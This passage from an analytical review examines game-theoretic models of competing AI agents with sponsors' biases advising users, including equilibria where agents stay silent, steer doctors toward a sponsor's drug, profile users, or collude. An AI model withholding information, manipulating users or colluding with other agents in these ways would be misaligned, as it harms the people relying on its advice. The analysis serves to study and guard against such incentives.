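The earlier example with three yes-or-no questions shows the difference. In its bad equilibrium, each agent reported only the dose of its own maker's drug. If the doctor must pick one agent, each of these reports is worth only 0.6 to her. If she picks A's agent, B's agent gets 0.35. B's agent would do better to offer the diagnosis instead, because the doctor would then get 0.8 and pick it, raising its own utility to 0.6, so the original reports are no longer an equilibrium.

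However, a user who picks one agent can never do better than the aligned benchmark, since that is the most any single agent can give her. In the same example, combining a diagnosis from one agent with a dose from the other would be worth 0.9 to her.

### What the user has to measure

The selection game drops the assumptions about information and instead requires the user to evaluate every agent accurately over her whole range of tasks. Collina and colleagues assume she does this perfectly, but their proof also works with small errors. Suppose her evaluation of any rule an agent might adopt is off by at most $e$. If she currently gets less than $V^*-2e$, an agent that switches to $C^*$ is sure to win the selection. Her loss is therefore at most the larger of $2\varepsilon$ and $2e$.

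Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 1,060 randomly drawn test cases are enough to measure five agents to within 0.05, with at most a 5 per cent chance that any of the measurements is further off. Measuring them to within 0.02 takes about 6,600 cases. Each agent has to handle every case, and someone has to know how good each resulting decision was.

The test cases also have to resemble the user's real ones. Suppose an agent always gives the right advice except on one rare disease, where it always recommends its sponsor's useless drug. If 1 per cent of the test cases involve that disease, the agent scores 0.99. In a specialist clinic where 20 per cent of patients have the disease, the same agent would score 0.80. Even with the right mix of cases, the guarantee is about the user's average utility, so a small average loss can fall entirely on a few patients. Evidence from agents that compete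 to be chosen bears on the separate question of whether real users can judge agents well enough.

### The three guarantees side by side

All three theorems assume that the market alignment condition holds with error $\varepsilon$, and that the agents are in equilibrium.

| | Theorem 1 | Theorem 5 | Theorem 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user does | Consults all agents and responds optimally | Consults all agents, reports her beliefs honestly and chooses by quantal response | Evaluates all agents, picks one and responds to it optimally |
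| Further assumption | Same-outcome condition, which holds if an aligned agent could teach her the exact best action | Substitutable information | Accurate evaluation of every agent over all her tasks |
| Benchmark | Aligned benchmark | First-best utility | Aligned benchmark |
| Largest loss | $2\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$, plus $\ln\lvert\mathcal A\rvert/\lambda$, plus estimation errors that grow quickly with $\lambda$ | $2\varepsilon$ |

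## Many users with different aims: personalised and uniform models

The guarantees so far cover one user, or a population that shares one utility function. But real users disagree, as when one doctor puts a patient's comfort first and another puts survival first, though both may rely on the same few AI systems. In their follow-up on personalisation, Collina and colleagues extend the selection game to many users. Each user picks the agent that is best for her and acts on what it tells her, while an agent's utility can depend on what every user does.

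In the *personalised game*, each agent commits to a separate conversation rule for each user, and a user observes only the rules that apply to her. Chatbots with accounts work this way when they draw on a user's past conversations or browsing history. In the *uniform game*, which Collina and colleagues call anonymous, each agent commits to one public rule for everybody, as with open-weight models, which anyone can download. A uniform model can still answer different questions differently, but it has to treat two users alike if they say the same things.

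### What the agents could all supply

The agents may now hold different private information, so Collina and colleagues use the benchmark based on shared conversation rules. Let $T$ be a set of agents that meet an alignment condition, and let $V_i$ be the most that user $i$ could get from a rule that every agent in $T$ could carry out.

Choosing $T$ involves a trade-off. Suppose two agents have full trial data and a third has only the published abstracts. Including the third in $T$ adds a utility function that can help match the user's, but it lowers her benchmark to what an aligned agent could do with the abstracts. If the other two are enough to match her utility, the third can be left out of $T$. It still competes but doesn't affect the benchmark.

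### Weak market alignment

The weaker of the two alignment conditions has two parts. The utility of each agent $j$ in $T$ must split into separate parts, one for each user:

$$\Big|U_j(a_1,\dots,a_n,y)-\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_{j,i}F_{j,i}(a_i,y)+c_j\Big)\Big|\le\varepsilon_P .$$

Here $F_{j,i}$ measures how much agent $j$ likes what user $i$ does, and $\lambda_{j,i}\ge0$ is the weight it gives her. Each user's utility must then be close to a non-negative sum of the parts that concern her:

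$$\Big|u_i(a_i,y)-\Big(\sum_{j\in T}w_{j,i}F_{j,i}(a_i,y)+c_i\Big)\Big|\le\varepsilon_U .$$

An agent can count towards a user's sum only if it gives her some weight, and every user needs at least one such agent.

In a market with $n$ doctors, the two drug makers meet this condition exactly. Each agent gets ½ for a suitable prescription and ½ for a sale, averaged over the doctors. So $F_{j,i}$ is the earlier utility from one doctor's prescription, $\lambda_{j,i}$ is $1/n$, and $w_{j,i}$ is 1. The condition would still hold if the makers cared more about some doctors than others, since that changes only $\lambda_{j,i}$.

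### Why personalised models serve every user

Suppose user $i$ gets well below $V_i$ in some equilibrium of the personalised game. Any agent in $T$ could change only the rule it offers her, replacing it with the shared rule that is best for her. She would pick that agent, because nothing else on offer is as good. The other users would not see the change and would act as before, so their parts of the agent's utility cancel when we compare the two situations. In equilibrium the agent does not gain from the switch, which leaves

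$$\lambda_{j,i}\,\mathbb E_{\text{new}}[F_{j,i}]\le\lambda_{j,i}\,\mathbb E_{\text{eq}}[F_{j,i}]+2\varepsilon_P .$$

Dividing by $\lambda_{j,i}$, multiplying by $w_{j,i}$ and adding up over the agents leads back to the single-user argument. Every user therefore gets, in every equilibrium, at least

$$V_i-2\varepsilon_U-2\varepsilon_P\sum_{j\in T}\frac{w_{j,i}}{\lambda_{j,i}} .$$

The last term can be very large for a user who matters little to the agents. If an agent gives her a weight of 0.01, it gains at most about a hundredth of a unit by serving her better, and a small error in the description of its utility can outweigh that gain. In the example of the two drug makers, the term equals $4n\varepsilon_P$, where $n$ is the number of doctors. An error of 0.001 allows a loss of 0.04 with ten doctors and 0.4 with a hundred, and with a thousand there is no guarantee.

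This is partly an artefact of how the condition measures error. The proof compares an agent's utility before and after one user changes her behaviour, so anything that depends only on the other users cancels, however complicated it is. Only errors that vary with her own action can hurt her. Treating a large group of like-minded people as a single user also keeps the weights from becoming tiny.

### Two agents that both stay silent

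Uniform models can fail completely under the same condition. Collina and colleagues prove this with an abstract game, which the following story fits.

An outbreak reaches two towns. One of ten equally likely strains is responsible, and each strain responds to a different drug. Each town has one doctor, who can prescribe one of the ten drugs or refer her patients to a specialist clinic. The right drug is worth 0.9 to her, a referral 0.1 and a wrong drug nothing. Guessing a drug has an expected value of 0.09, so without further information she refers her patients to the clinic.

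Two agents know the strain. Agent 1's company sells drugs in town 1 and owns the clinic in town 2, while agent 2's company sells drugs in town 2 and owns the clinic in town 1. Agent 1 gets utility of 1/3 if doctor 1 prescribes the right drug, plus 2/3 if doctor 2 makes a referral, and agent 2's utility is the same with the doctors swapped. Weak market alignment holds exactly, because doctor 1's utility is 0.9 times agent 1's interest in the right drug plus 0.1 times agent 2's interest in a referral, and doctor 2's utility is the same with the agents swapped.

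| What the agents do | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Either tells both doctors the strain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent 1 tells only doctor 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 tells doctor 1, and agent 2 tells doctor 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Uniform models allow only the first two rows and compromises between them. The doctors have the same preferences and the same information, so they react to any uniform rule in the same way. If some rule leads each of them to prescribe with probability $p$, the agent that adopts it gets at most

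$$\frac{p}{3}+\frac{2(1-p)}{3}=\frac23-\frac p3 .$$

Silence is an equilibrium because neither agent can gain by speaking. Each doctor then gets 0.1, whereas an aligned agent would have given her 0.9. Other numbers can bring this gap arbitrarily close to 1. Telling everybody is also an equilibrium, since neither agent can undo the other's disclosure, but both agents prefer silence.

When the agents can personalise what they tell each doctor, they no longer both stay silent. Agent 1 can raise its own utility from 2/3 to 1 by informing only doctor 1. This leaves agent 2 with zero utility, so it does better by informing doctor 2. Both doctors then learn the strain, and each agent gets half the utility it had when both were silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to a result by Thisse and Vives (1988), in which firms that can charge each customer a different price compete their prices down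 to cost.

The silent equilibrium requires the agents to swap roles between the towns. To match doctor 1's utility, agent 1's total utility needs 18 times the weight of agent 2's, and for doctor 2 the ratio is reversed. Uniform models could do well if one set of weights on the agents suited every user, because a weighted sum of the agents' utilities would equal a weighted sum of the users' utilities. Suppose also that the agents share the same information, any of them can reveal all of it, and no user is ever indifferent between two actions. Then whenever any user did worse than they would with full information, some agent would gain by telling everyone the truth. One set of weights suits every doctor if both drug makers divide their attention among doctors in the same proportions. Collina and colleagues don't discuss the case of shared weights, but the result follows from the single-user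 proof.

### Strong market alignment

Their own remedy for uniform models is a stricter condition. Each agent's utility must be close to a non-negative sum of the users' utilities:

$$\Big|U_j(a_1,\dots,a_n,y)-\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_{j,i}\,u_i(a_i,y)+c_j\Big)\Big|\le\varepsilon ,$$

and every user must have a positive weight from at least one agent in $T$. Such an agent is benevolent but has favourites. It may care a hundred times more about one user than about another, but apart from the error $\varepsilon$ it never gains from a user's loss. The condition fails in the outbreak, with an error of at least 1/3, because agent 1 prefers a referral by doctor 2 to the right prescription by 2/3, while she prefers the prescription.

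Suppose also that each agent in $T$ has one rule that is best for all users at once, as it does when it can reveal everything it knows. Theorem 4.3 then guarantees each user at least

$$V_i-\frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_i^*},$$

where $\lambda_i^*$ is the largest weight that any agent in $T$ gives her. If she got less, the agent that cares most about her could adopt its best-for-everyone rule. She would gain more than $2\varepsilon/\lambda_i^*$ and no other user would lose, so the agent's utility would rise.

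This argument depends little on competition, since a single agent with exact strong alignment and a positive weight for every user would reveal everything even without rivals. Additional agents matter because they may give weight to users whom the others neglect.

Strong market alignment also does not cover the commercial bias that motivated the theory. With one doctor, the closest fit to a drug maker's utility gives the doctor's utility a weight of ½ and has an error of 0.25. The theorem then allows a loss of 2 × 0.25/0.5 = 1, the largest possible, and no other weight gives a better bound. On survey data, too, Collina and colleagues find the strong condition harder to satisfy than the weak one.

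### Asking users who they are

When messages are too short to reveal everything, a rule that suits one user may waste another's time. Theorem 4.4 covers this case, again under strong alignment. An agent can use the first round to ask the user her type and the remaining rounds to run the best shared rule for that type. She has no reason to lie, since the rule for her own type is by definition the best for her. *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022) also has receivers report their types, but with only one sender.

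The price is one round of conversation. Let $\Delta_j$ be the most that any user would lose by giving up the best full-length rule agent $j$ could offer her for her best shared rule with one round fewer. Write $\Lambda_j$ for the total weight that agent $j$ gives to all users. Measured against a benchmark that is also one round shorter, a user's loss is at most

$$\frac{(\Lambda_j-\lambda_{j,i})\,\Delta_j+2\varepsilon}{\lambda_{j,i}}$$

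for whichever agent $j$ makes this smallest. The bound is weak when the agent cares much more about everyone else than about her. If the agent cares about all users equally, the alignment is exact and $\Delta_j$ is 0.001, the allowed loss is 0.1 with 101 users and 1 with 1,001.

Collina and colleagues expect $\Delta_j$ to be small in long conversations because one round matters little. This is reasonable when the agents hold the same information. But if agent $j$ knows much more than the others in $T$, $\Delta_j$ also includes what its users would lose when it restricts itself to shared information, and longer conversations do not reduce that loss.

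### When a new user arrives

A market that meets either condition can stop meeting it when a user with unusual aims joins. Collina and colleagues let each agent's utility depend on the new user's action in any way, while its utility from the existing users shrinks by a fixed proportion.

In the personalised game, existing users keep the same guarantees under Theorem 5.1 when a new user joins. Improving the rule for an existing user does not change what the newcomer does, so the term she adds cancels. The theorem includes no guarantee for the newcomer.

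In the uniform game, adding a user can make the outcome worse for others. The example for Theorem 5.2 starts with one agent and one user, who might be a doctor choosing between a safe option and two treatments that are equally likely to be right. The right treatment is worth 1 to her and the safe option 2/3. The agent's utility is half of hers, so it tells her which treatment is right. A second doctor with the same preferences then arrives. The agent now gets half of its old utility, plus ½ if the second doctor chooses the safe option. If it reveals the right treatment to both doctors, it gets ¼. If it says nothing, both choose the safe option and it gets 1/6 + ½ = 2/3. The agent therefore says nothing, and the first doctor's utility drops from 1 to 2/3.

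This example has only one agent, so we can infer little from it about competitive markets. Adding a single rival that still cared only about the first doctor would restore the good outcome. The rival would get ½ by revealing the truth and ⅓ by staying silent, so it would reveal the truth, and both doctors would learn it because the rival's model is uniform. A new user is a danger to existing users mainly when she changes the incentives of every agent they depend on.

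### Votes, market shares and users who affect one another

Both conditions require an agent's utility to be a sum of separate amounts, one from each user. Collina and colleagues mention companies and campaigns that care how many people buy a product, prescribe a drug or vote for a candidate, and simple counts like these meet the requirement. Market share also meets it if every doctor prescribes exactly one drug, because the total is then fixed. If doctors may also prescribe nothing, the amount one more sale adds to a maker's share depends on what the other doctors prescribe. The sale adds 17 percentage points if the maker had one sale out of two, but only 8 if it had one out of ten.

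When agents care only about a group's decision, they may have no reason to inform every member. Suppose three doctors on a hospital committee vote on whether to stock drug A or drug B, each wanting to choose the better one. Each drug maker's agent gets ½ if the committee picks the better drug and another ½ if it picks the maker's own. In one equilibrium, both agents tell two of the doctors the truth and tell the third nothing. The two informed doctors always agree, so the third can never change the result, and neither agent gains by informing her. If she thinks A is better with probability 0.6, she votes for A and is right 60 per cent of the time, even though both agents offer personalised models. If the agents had cared about each vote separately, B's agent would have told her the truth.

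Goals like this are common in models with a single persuader. In *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019), for example, the persuader's payoff can depend in any way on which people act.

Collina and colleagues assume that a user's utility depends only on her own action and the state, but users can also affect one another directly. *Media Competition and Social Disagreement* (Perego and Yuksel, 2022) studies voters who each get news from one outlet before approving or rejecting a policy. All voters care equally about the policy's general quality but disagree about its ideological aspects, and an outlet that reports more on one of these has to report less on the rest. As competition grows, outlets specialise in what particular groups of voters care about and neglect general quality. Each voter becomes better informed about her own concerns and pays less for the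 news. Yet Perego and Yuksel prove that in large enough societies competition leaves every voter worse off, because other people's votes increasingly move the outcome away from what she wants.

Their outlets seek profit and have no stake in the vote, so the result does not contradict the theorem on personalised models. But it means that giving each user the best information for her own purposes can harm all of them when they make a decision together. Users of personalised models may also cause congestion for one another by sharing computing capacity. *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026) models users who weigh better personalisation against this congestion.

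### Private promises and public ones

The case for personalisation also relies on agents committing to their rules. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) considers a speaker who cannot commit to a rule or prove what he says. A politician who wants everyone's vote will privately tell both liberal and conservative constituents that he is on their side, so neither group believes him. If he has to address both together, a lie that pleases one group loses him support from the other, so he may become credible. But speaking in public can also stop a speaker from being honest with a listener he would have told the truth in private.

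Verifiable evidence changes this. According to *Lobbying with two audiences*, a speaker who can certify statements will be fully honest in public only if full honesty is also possible with both listeners in private, but full honesty can be possible in private and not in public. Collina and colleagues' agents, which commit to their rules, can likewise be informative in private and silent in public. If providers could quietly change how their models treat a particular user, the older result for uncommitted speakers would be the better guide, and uniform models might be more trustworthy.

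### Profiling and manipulation

Without competition, personalised models can be worse for users than uniform ones. In the outbreak example, if agent 1 were the only agent, it would inform doctor 1, keep doctor 2 ignorant and get its maximum utility of 1. Users whom only one agent cares about are in a similar position, even in a market with many agents.

The theory also assumes protections that real users lack. A user in the personalised game knows how each agent will treat her, draws the right conclusion from everything it says, and never changes what she wants. An agent therefore cannot use knowledge of her age, politics or anxieties to mislead her.

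Experiments have given mixed results on how much such knowledge helps a model persuade real people. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponents, but also large studies in which targeting added little to a strong generic prompt. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that in large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), the factual richness of a model's answers mattered more than personalisation or model size. If that holds generally, abandoning personalisation would remove only part of the danger, because a uniform model can also overwhelm people with well-chosen facts.

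There is least evidence about long relationships between users and chatbots. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalised its messages, and most of the research it reviewed used one-off scenarios, such as rating a single message. A chatbot that remembers a user for years has many more opportunities to persuade them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but concedes that such systems might gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. The theorem does not capture this harm because it takes the user's utility function as fixed. Under that assumption, a doctor would count as well served even if an agent had slowly taught them to prefer its sponsor's drug.

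Providers can also use the same data for other purposes. Online news outlets already use their data on readers to tailor the news and to sell more precisely targeted advertising, as Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026) describe in *News Consumption in the Digital Age*.

A more immediate problem is that personalised models are harder to test. A uniform model behaves the same way for everyone, so one hospital's evaluation is useful to every hospital with similar patients. With personalised models, the roughly 1,060 test cases needed to measure five agents to within 0.05 would measure only how the agents treat the account that ran the tests. A doctor would have to repeat the tests from her own account, and an auditor who opened a new account might never see the rule she gets. The approach behind Theorem 4.4 avoids much of this problem because the user tells a public model what she needs at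 the start of the conversation, and anyone can test how the model responds to each type of user. But the theorem requires strong market alignment, which the drug makers' agents do not have.

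## Measurements: does the condition hold, and do simulated equilibria obey the bound?

Nobody has measured the utility functions of commercial AI agents, so the existing experiments use substitutes. Collina and colleagues take scores and survey answers from language models and check whether a weighted sum of them comes closer to a user's utility than any single model's scores or answers do. They also simulate small markets with made-up payoffs to see how the user fares in equilibrium.

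### Moral judgements and film ratings

The first experiment uses 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset of moral situations. The language model gpt-4.1-mini plays the user. Its prompt is to judge as an ordinary person with common sense would and to score each action from 0 (definitely wrong) to 100 (definitely right). Another model, gpt-4.1, rewrites this prompt in 100 ways, and gpt-4.1-mini scores the scenarios again under each version. These 100 sets of scores represent agents whose developers all tried but failed to match the user's utility.

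In the second experiment, the user's utility for a film is its average rating from real people in the MovieLens database. Each of the 100 agents is gpt-4.1-mini with a different version of a prompt to rate films as an average viewer would.

Collina and colleagues compare the closest single agent with a plain average and with the best non-negative weighted sum. They choose the weights on four fifths of the items and measure the error on the rest. The table shows the results for 100 agents.

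| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in mean squared error, weights of any size | 52% | 75% |
| Cut in mean squared error, weights that add up to 1 | 52% | 71% |
| Agents with a positive weight, weights of any size | about 18 | about 26 |

Both cuts are relative to the best single agent. Both are also cuts in squared error, which makes them look larger than they are. A 52 per cent cut in squared error reduces the typical error by 31 per cent, and a 75 per cent cut halves it.

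Some of the gain may also come from correcting rating differences that don't affect recommendations. An agent that rates every film half a star too high would recommend the same films as the user, and it is perfectly aligned under the theory, which allows for a constant offset. But the paper describes no rescaling or shift for the single-agent baseline, so the offset is measured as misalignment in the experiment. A weighted sum can remove this error by mixing agents that rate too high with agents that rate too low.

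The plain average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single agent. This counts against the idea that competition averages out random training errors. If the 100 agents' errors were independent and zero on average, the plain average would have about a hundredth of a typical agent's squared error. The agents must therefore share errors, and the good fits depend on finding a minority whose errors offset one another.

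Collina and colleagues then repeated both experiments with more varied agents. For ETHICS they wrote six prompts, including ones for a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst and a social justice advocate, and for MovieLens they wrote prompts for fans of six genres. Rephrasing these prompts again gave 100 agents, and the results were similar.

In both versions of the ETHICS experiment, gpt-4.1-mini plays the user as well as all the agents. Any bias the model has under every prompt therefore also affects the user's scores and does not count as an error. MovieLens is a better test because its ratings come from people, but its user is an average viewer, who may be easier to match than any particular person.

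### Survey respondents and demographic groups

OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research surveys, contains the answers of individual Americans and the answer probabilities of nine language models from 2023 or earlier. Collina and colleagues give a respondent a utility of 1 for the answer she chose and 0 for the others. A model's utility for an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer. For 50 random respondents in each of four surveys, the best weighted sum of the models' utilities consistently had a lower average error than the best single model, and errors generally fell as the number of models grew.

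These improvements can still leave a respondent with no guarantee. Suppose that on one question all nine models give the same alternative a higher probability than the answer she chose. Every weighted sum then ranks that alternative at least as high as her answer, while her utility is 1 for her answer and 0 for the alternative. The alignment error is therefore at least 0.5, and the theorem does not rule out her losing all of her utility. Someone who answers dozens of questions can easily disagree with all nine models in this way at least once.

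In the follow-up on personalisation, Collina and colleagues treat demographic groups as the users. A group's utility for an answer is the share of its members who chose it. They use surveys from 2017 and 2021 and divide respondents in nine ways, such as by political ideology, religion and income. Weighted sums again fit better than single models, but the fit varied between groups. Among the ideological groups, very conservative respondents were always the hardest to match. The typical error for the hardest groups was 5 to 20 per cent above the average for their division.

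This experiment tests only half of weak market alignment. The other half, the requirement that utilities split up by user, holds by construction because the experiment defines each model's utility as an average of separate terms, one per group.

Errors were 30 to 40 per cent larger for strong alignment than for weak alignment, although the two fits approximate different quantities. The weights are a bigger problem. With uniform models, a group may lose up to $2\varepsilon/\lambda^*$, where $\lambda^*$ is the largest weight that any model gives it. With only one model available, $1/\lambda^*$ for the worst-served political group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000. Even at 7, an error of just over 0.07 removes the guarantee. Adding one or two models reduced $1/\lambda^*$ by orders of magnitude, but religious groups needed four or five models in total before it settled.

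Some of this factor is unavoidable under the experiment's definitions. Even if a model's answers matched every group's exactly, $1/\lambda^*$ would still equal the number of groups, because each group's share of the model's utility is one divided by that number. With five groups, the allowed loss would then be $10\varepsilon$. Splitting the population into more groups did not help, because $1/\lambda^*$ grew faster than the fitting error fell as the number of groups rose from two to five.

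### A small average error can hide a large one

The theorems depend on the largest error over all outcomes, but these fits minimise the average squared error. Even with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 over 1,000 scenarios, the weighted sum could be off by 1 in two of them.

Collina and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that a small average error is necessary but not sufficient. They report averages because they think finding the exact largest error over all states and combinations of users' actions would take too much computation. But for 1,000 scores and 100 agents, a standard linear programme can quickly find the weights that minimise the largest error. They could therefore have reported the quantity the theorem uses for the ETHICS and MovieLens experiments, at least for the items they sampled.

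The weaker requirement for the selection game uses averages over equilibrium outcomes, which the agents influence. If every agent undervalues an unpatented drug, the agents may steer the doctor away from it in just those cases where the weighted sum fits her utility worst. This could happen even if the weighted sum fits well on randomly chosen cases.

### Simulated markets

Collina and colleagues simulated a simple form of the selection game, in which the user has no information of her own and each agent's conversation rule recommends one action for each state. They used three payoff tables. Two are invented and have five agents each. The third uses MovieLens ratings and has six agents, which represent fans of different genres.

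They looked for equilibria in two ways. In *best-response dynamics*, each agent starts with the rule it would choose if it had no rivals, and the user picks the rule that is best for her. The agents she did not pick then take turns looking for a new rule that she would switch to and that they prefer to the one she is using. The process stops when no agent has such a rule. The second method enumerates the possible rules to find the equilibrium that is worst for the user. It needs to check only cases in which all agents offer the same rule, because an equilibrium remains an equilibrium if the unchosen agents copy the chosen one.

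The second invented table shows how this works. Its states and actions are abstract, but they could be three diseases, three drugs and a mild treatment, H. Drug A is right for the first disease, B for the second and C for the third. The right drug is worth 0.92 to the user, H 0.78 and a wrong drug 0.10. Every agent gets 0.70 from H. Agent 1 gets 0.95 when the user takes A for the first disease, but 0.10 when the user takes the right drug for either of the other diseases. Agent 2 favours B for the second disease in the same way, and agent 3 favours C for the third.

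If these three agents compete and the diseases are equally likely, the process can run as follows.

| Rule the user follows for the three diseases | User | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, H, H (agent 1's first offer) | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, B, H (agent 2's reply) | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| A, B, C (agent 3's reply) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The user adopts a new rule only if she prefers it, so her utility rises at every step. She ends up with the right drug for every disease, and checking the other rules shows that these agents have no equilibrium that is worse for her. All three agents would have preferred her to use H for everything, which would have given each of them 0.70.

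Across the three tables, the user never got less than the theorem guarantees. In a few cases with a positive alignment error, she got exactly the guaranteed amount, but she usually got more. In about a quarter of the MovieLens markets, best-response dynamics led to a better outcome than the worst equilibrium. Her utility tended to rise as agents joined, and in most cases adding a second agent raised it significantly.

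No correct simulation can violate a proven theorem, so the useful finding is how far the user's utility ends up above the bound. But the bound often rules out little, because the user's utility varies so little. In the first invented table, it runs only from 0.47 to 0.585, so an alignment error of 0.06 allows her to lose more than the whole range. If the table's three states are equally likely, the best decisions give her 0.577 and the worst 0.520, so with an error of 0.03 even the worst decisions satisfy the bound. In the MovieLens table, choosing the lowest-rated film in every genre would lower her utility by less than 0.08, so an error of 0.04 has the same effect.

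In the simulations, lower alignment error also went with higher utility for the user. However, Collina and colleagues calculate this error only over equilibrium outcomes and the user's best actions, in line with the weaker requirement. In the three-agent example, the equilibrium outcomes coincide with the user's best actions, so the calculated error is 0. Under the full condition, the error is at least 0.07, because all the agents prefer using H for everything, which lowers the user's utility by 0.14. The calculated error is therefore low partly because the equilibrium is good, which is what the error is supposed to predict.

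The simulated user is also less capable than the one in the theory. In the example, Agent 2 first offers to recommend C for the first disease, B for the second and H for the third. A user who knew this rule could work out the disease from the recommendation and take the right drug every time, which would give her 0.92. The simulated user follows the recommendation and gets 0.60. The theorem for the selection game still covers her, since any agent could offer to recommend her best action in every state, but the simulations do not test how well users interpret slanted advice.

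### Do existing models make different mistakes?

Most of the agents in these experiments are the same language model with different prompts. Studies of separately developed models give some idea of how much variety a real market offers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. On another set the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying from several leading providers may therefore add less variety than a buyer would expect from the number of brands.

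The overlap in models' errors varies widely between pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives results for four example pairs on hard science questions. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, both models gave the same wrong answer to between 2 and 47 per cent, depending on the pair.

Shared errors also limit the value of voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Competition could in principle do better than voting, because a model with the right answer may have an incentive to convince the user of it. The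 test did not give the models this incentive, and it gave the user no way to tell which model was right.

However, these are mistakes about facts, and the market alignment condition concerns aims. If every agent believes the same falsehood, an aligned agent with the same information would believe it too. The shared mistake hurts the user but also lowers the aligned benchmark, so the condition can still hold.

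Kim and colleagues' third test is closer to a comparison of utilities. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the gaps between their ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65. If all agents' errors have the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, averaging $k$ agents leaves a fraction

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

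of the variance of a single agent's error. With $\rho=0.65$ and 100 agents, this is 0.6535, about what one and a half independent agents would achieve. The earlier calculation that 415 agents are enough for an alignment error of 0.1 assumed independent errors, so it does not apply to models this similar.

### Do existing models have different values?

In *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), ten leading American and Chinese models chose between actions in 3,000 everyday dilemmas. Each action expressed one of ten basic values, such as security or tradition, so a model's choices gave it a profile of ten numbers. The correlation between any two models' profiles was at least 0.99, while for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

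Correlation suits this question because, like the market alignment condition, it ignores added constants and positive rescaling. Any weighted sum of ten nearly identical profiles is nearly identical to them. If two people's profiles have a correlation of −0.79, at least one of them must have a correlation of 0.33 or less with any such sum. The models' average profile matched the human average much better, with a correlation of 0.99. Some of the spread among people is probably noise, because each person's profile came from only about 107 answers.

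Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in five countries which of several chatbot responses they preferred. They placed the people and 21 models on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. In English, nearly all the models' responses were secular and favoured self-expression. Only 41 per cent of the people scored at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both scales. A weighted average cannot fall below the lowest score, so at most 41 per cent of people were inside the models' convex hull on these scales. (Rescaling could bring in a few more, but it cannot turn a set of secular models into a traditional one.)

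When Zhang and colleagues asked the models for four responses that represented diverse values, the share of cases with at least one traditional response rose from 15 to 60 per cent. The narrow range of answers is therefore default behaviour, which providers or users can change. Whether a provider has a reason to change it depends on the provider's own utility.

Not all studies find convergence. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) reports that models differ from one another and from a representative human sample in the moral considerations they rely on, and that the differences grow with capability. But *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) reports that ten models from nine providers rank moral considerations very similarly. Sanctity, the concern with purity, had the lowest average score in all ten. If these scores reflected the agents'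 utilities, no weighted sum of those utilities could put sanctity first, even if the user did.

Similar wording is weaker evidence. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured an average similarity of 71 to 82 per cent between different models' answers to open-ended requests. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the earlier study had no human answers for comparison. They also found that 20 to 32 per cent of answer pairs with different ideas exceeded its similarity threshold of 0.8 because both answered the same request. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares 23 models with people in 13 languages and still finds less variety among the models. Switching models added some variety, since the average similarity was 0.75 between different models and 0.86 between repeated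 answers from one model.

Shared values are a problem for users with unusual values, but not for a user who holds them too, because every agent's utility is then close to hers. The studies are less relevant to rival sponsors, whose biases would differ because their products do. No model in these studies was known to be backed by a drug maker whose sales depended on the answers.

The most direct attempt to measure models' utilities is *Utility Engineering* (2025), which fits a utility function to a model's stated choices between pairs of outcomes. The fitted functions became more alike as models became more capable, and the models' political values were tightly clustered. But a model's stated preferences can differ from what benefits its provider. A model's answers might favor the cheaper of two equally good drugs even though its provider earns more from the other. In the theory, the provider's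 gains determine how it trains the next version. Testing the condition for a sponsored medical system would therefore require data on how the sponsor's revenue changes with what doctors prescribe.

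## Collusion, commitment and the difficulty of finding an equilibrium

The market alignment condition concerns only the agents' utilities, but the guarantee also requires each agent to act independently of the others, keep to the conversation rule it deploys, and notice when a different rule would increase its utility. Real AI agents and their providers may not do any of these things.

### A cartel of two lawyers

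In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its rule alone, but two agents may still gain by changing theirs together. In the courtroom game where the prosecutor's and the defence lawyer's payoffs add up to the judge's, the judge learns the truth and gets a payoff of 2 in every equilibrium. The lawyers could instead agree on a joint plan that counts the defence lawyer's payoff three times as much as the prosecutor's.

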